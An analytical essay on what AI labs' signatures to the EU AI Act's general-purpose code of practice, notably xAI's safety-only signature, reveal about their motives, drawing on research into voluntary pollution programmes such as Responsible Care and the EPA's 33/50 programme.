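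By early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the firms that had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. This pledge adds little, because these companies had all made similar promises before.

A lab can only accept or reject a yes-or-no pledge as a whole. A lab that likes safety thresholds but hates publishing them gives the same answer as one that likes both, or one that cares about neither and wants the publicity. The Code's three chapters can be signed separately, which allows eight possible answers, and each shows which chapters a lab considers worth signing. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which shows that it expected to gain from signing that chapter and to lose from signing the other two. It doesn't show that xAI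 values safety highly.

The option to sign only some chapters also makes a full signature a little more informative than agreement to a pledge that labs must accept or reject whole. Google had publicly worried that the rules would slow European AI and could have left out the copyright chapter, but it signed all three, though it may have done so only to avoid the bad press that a partial signature would bring.

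Nearly every signatory signed all the chapters, as far as the public list shows. The chapters give us extra information about one newer lab.

### Two readings of xAI's choice

xAI's own explanation was that it supports safety work and finds much of the rest harmful to innovation. A less flattering reading is that it took the chapter that was cheapest for it.

The safety chapter is the most demanding of the three, but Article 55 already binds xAI, so signing adds only the requirements that go beyond the law. That added burden is lighter because xAI can set its own risk tiers and keep most of the evidence out of public view. Signing also gives xAI an accepted way to comply, which is especially valuable because Article 55 is so vague.

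The copyright chapter has fixed rules, some of which outsiders can check. If a crawler identifies itself honestly, a newspaper can see in its server logs whether the crawler ignored robots.txt. Such a breach is much easier to catch than a badly chosen risk tier. A lab that wants as much web data as possible would have reason to decline these rules and accept the safety ones, even if it had no interest in safety.

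Signing the transparency chapter would have added little to what the Act already requires of xAI, so a lab that only wanted to minimize its compliance burden would probably have signed it. A wish to keep its training data secret better explains why xAI refused both the transparency and copyright chapters, and it fits xAI's lawsuit against California's disclosure law. xAI's objection to those chapters therefore looks sincere. But a lab can be secretive about data whether or not it cares about safety, so this doesn't test xAI's claim that it supports AI safety.

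The evidence for that half has to come from xAI's safety record, which is mostly unfavourable. A lab that took its own honesty limit seriously would have delayed the coding model that exceeded it, or explained the exception beforehand. Reports of a tiny safety team also count against xAI. In its favour, it admitted a testing error, apparently by choice, and published its broadest model card when no European deadline was near.

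The record fits convenience better than concern for safety as xAI's reason for signing the chapter. The evidence isn't conclusive, partly because a badly run lab can have sincere intentions. xAI could also have refused to sign anything, as Meta did, and by signing it gave the AI Office a detailed text to hold it to on the gravest risks. The signature itself seems to be little evidence about xAI's motives either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

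### Voluntary programmes in other industries

Economists have studied the same problem for decades, mainly in pollution control. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a polluter that bargains with a regulator over a voluntary agreement. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a mandatory standard. Their related paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), focuses on how that threat leads firms to negotiate.

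In the model, a firm compares the cost of a voluntary agreement with the expected cost of regulation. Suppose a mandatory standard would cost the firm €40 million and the firm sees a 50 per cent chance of getting one. It will accept any agreement that costs less than €20 million. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, that limit falls to €4 million. How much the environment gains depends on how credible the threat is and which side bargains better.

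The firm in this model signs even though it doesn't care about the environment, so good motives aren't needed to explain a voluntary signature. The EU has already passed its law, and the remaining uncertainty is how strictly the AI Office will apply it. A lab can make the same calculation by comparing the cost of following the code with the expected cost of proving compliance another way.

#### Responsible Care

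The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt over 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

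King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took each facility's toxic emissions from a public inventory, weighted the chemicals by how dangerous they were, and compared the facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Then they looked at which firms had joined and whether joining made them cleaner.

Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or facilities. The safest conclusion is that membership didn't speed up improvement. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise progress that had little to do with the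 programme.

The programme later became stricter. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the study by noting that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry, where operators set up their own safety institute, backed by a federal regulator. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite earlier research that judged this arrangement highly successful, though it involved few companies and little competition. In a later Tuck School of Business summary, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and often on third parties to check compliance.

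#### The 33/50 programme

Like the EU code, the American 33/50 programme was run by a regulator. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency began inviting companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels, by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 firms, of which 1,294 joined. Firms that missed the targets faced no penalty.

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied which of about 320 manufacturing firms joined the voluntary programme, what happened to their pollution, and how inspectors treated them afterwards. The data covered 1989 to 1995. To separate the programme's effect from the kind of firm that joined, they estimated each firm's likelihood of joining and corrected for it.

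- Firms already under scrutiny joined more often. A recent enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.
- Joining brought lighter treatment. By 1995 it had reduced inspections by 26 to 37 per cent, depending on the model, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. The EPA had officially promised that joining would make no difference to enforcement.
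- Joining also reduced pollution, by over 45 per cent of the participants' average 1990 releases. Most of the effect came in the first year.

If this is right, firms joined partly to face fewer inspections and then did cut their pollution, so signing predicted better conduct even though it was weak evidence of good motives.

Vidovic and Khanna dispute the programme's effect on pollution. In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007), they agree that it may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but attribute the fall in emissions to a trend that was already under way. Their later paper, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), treats 33/50 as a programme with no special incentive to join, which conflicts with the lighter enforcement that Innes and Sam found. 33/50 looks like the EU code if joining brought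 unadvertised leniency from inspectors, and otherwise looks more like a summit pledge.

Part of the dispute may come from the data. Bi and Khanna (2012) recorded which facilities took part, whereas the earlier studies with mixed results had used participation by firms. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* also used facility data and found participants 38 per cent more likely to adopt practices that prevent pollution. EPA (2016) reviewed the research in a working paper and called the evidence on national voluntary programmes mixed.

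#### How far the comparison goes

The code most resembles the two programmes in who joins. In both, companies that polluted more or were more closely watched were more likely to sign up, so joining was not a sign of good conduct. AI labs have similar reasons to sign the EU code, and the Commission openly offers signatories the benefit that Innes and Sam think the EPA quietly gave participants. Responsible Care also let each company set its own targets, as the code's safety chapter does. The code's enforcement is closer to the nuclear industry's, because a regulator can step in.

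The comparison fails partly because firms in 33/50 promised cuts beyond what the law required, while the code mostly spells out duties that labs already have. Signing should therefore change a lab's conduct less than joining 33/50 changed a firm's, if joining had any effect. EPA (2016) also notes that a threat of regulation applies to all polluters, so any gap between participants and non-participants should shrink over time. Signatories and non-signatories of the code may become more alike for the same reason.

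The largest difference is that AI safety is harder to measure than chemical pollution. King and Lenox had data on the pounds of each chemical released at thousands of sites. No one can count the catastrophes a lab avoided, and benchmark scores aren't comparable when a lab changes the test. Even with perfect data, five or ten providers would be too few for a statistical comparison to show whether signing had made them safer.

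### Behaviour that would reveal more

A lab could give stronger evidence that it is careful than a signature by doing something that the code doesn't require and that a careless lab would find expensive or embarrassing. For example, it could publish its full risk tiers and its outside evaluators' unedited findings. Suppose that 30 per cent of careful labs would do this and 5 per cent of careless ones. These numbers are also invented, but they give a ratio of 6, which would raise an observer's estimate of the chance that the lab is careful from 50 to 86 per cent.

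Doing more than the code requires matters most when no deadline is near. On 31 July, two days before the Commission could issue fines, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had publicly explained how its safety and transparency work matches the code. The explanation gave outsiders more to check than a signature alone, but its timing makes it weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without the threat of fines.

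A lab can also do more than it is required to without signing. If Inkling is below the systemic-risk threshold, the outside tests that Thinking Machines arranged for it are an example. Even without the detailed scores, these tests are better evidence of care than a signature from a lab that published nothing similar.

Holding back a finished model because it failed the lab's own test would be even stronger evidence of caution, as long as outsiders could see the test and the result. A careless lab could easily issue a press release about caution, but it would be much less willing to lose months of sales.

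Signatures don't carry over when the AI Office revises the code, so each lab will have to decide again whether to sign, and may drop a chapter it once accepted. If enforcement has weakened by then, signing again would reveal more about a lab's motives than the original signature did, because a lab that had signed only out of fear of enforcement would have less reason to sign again.

*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* followed about 12,000 plants until 2013, long after the 33/50 programme closed in 1995. While it ran, participants adopted more practices than non-participants, both to avoid creating waste and to recycle or treat it. Afterwards they kept their lead only in recycling and treatment, with a shift towards treatment. This suggests looking at which practices labs keep when pressure eases. A lab might similarly keep the filters it has already built but cut back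 on the slow testing that could delay its next model.
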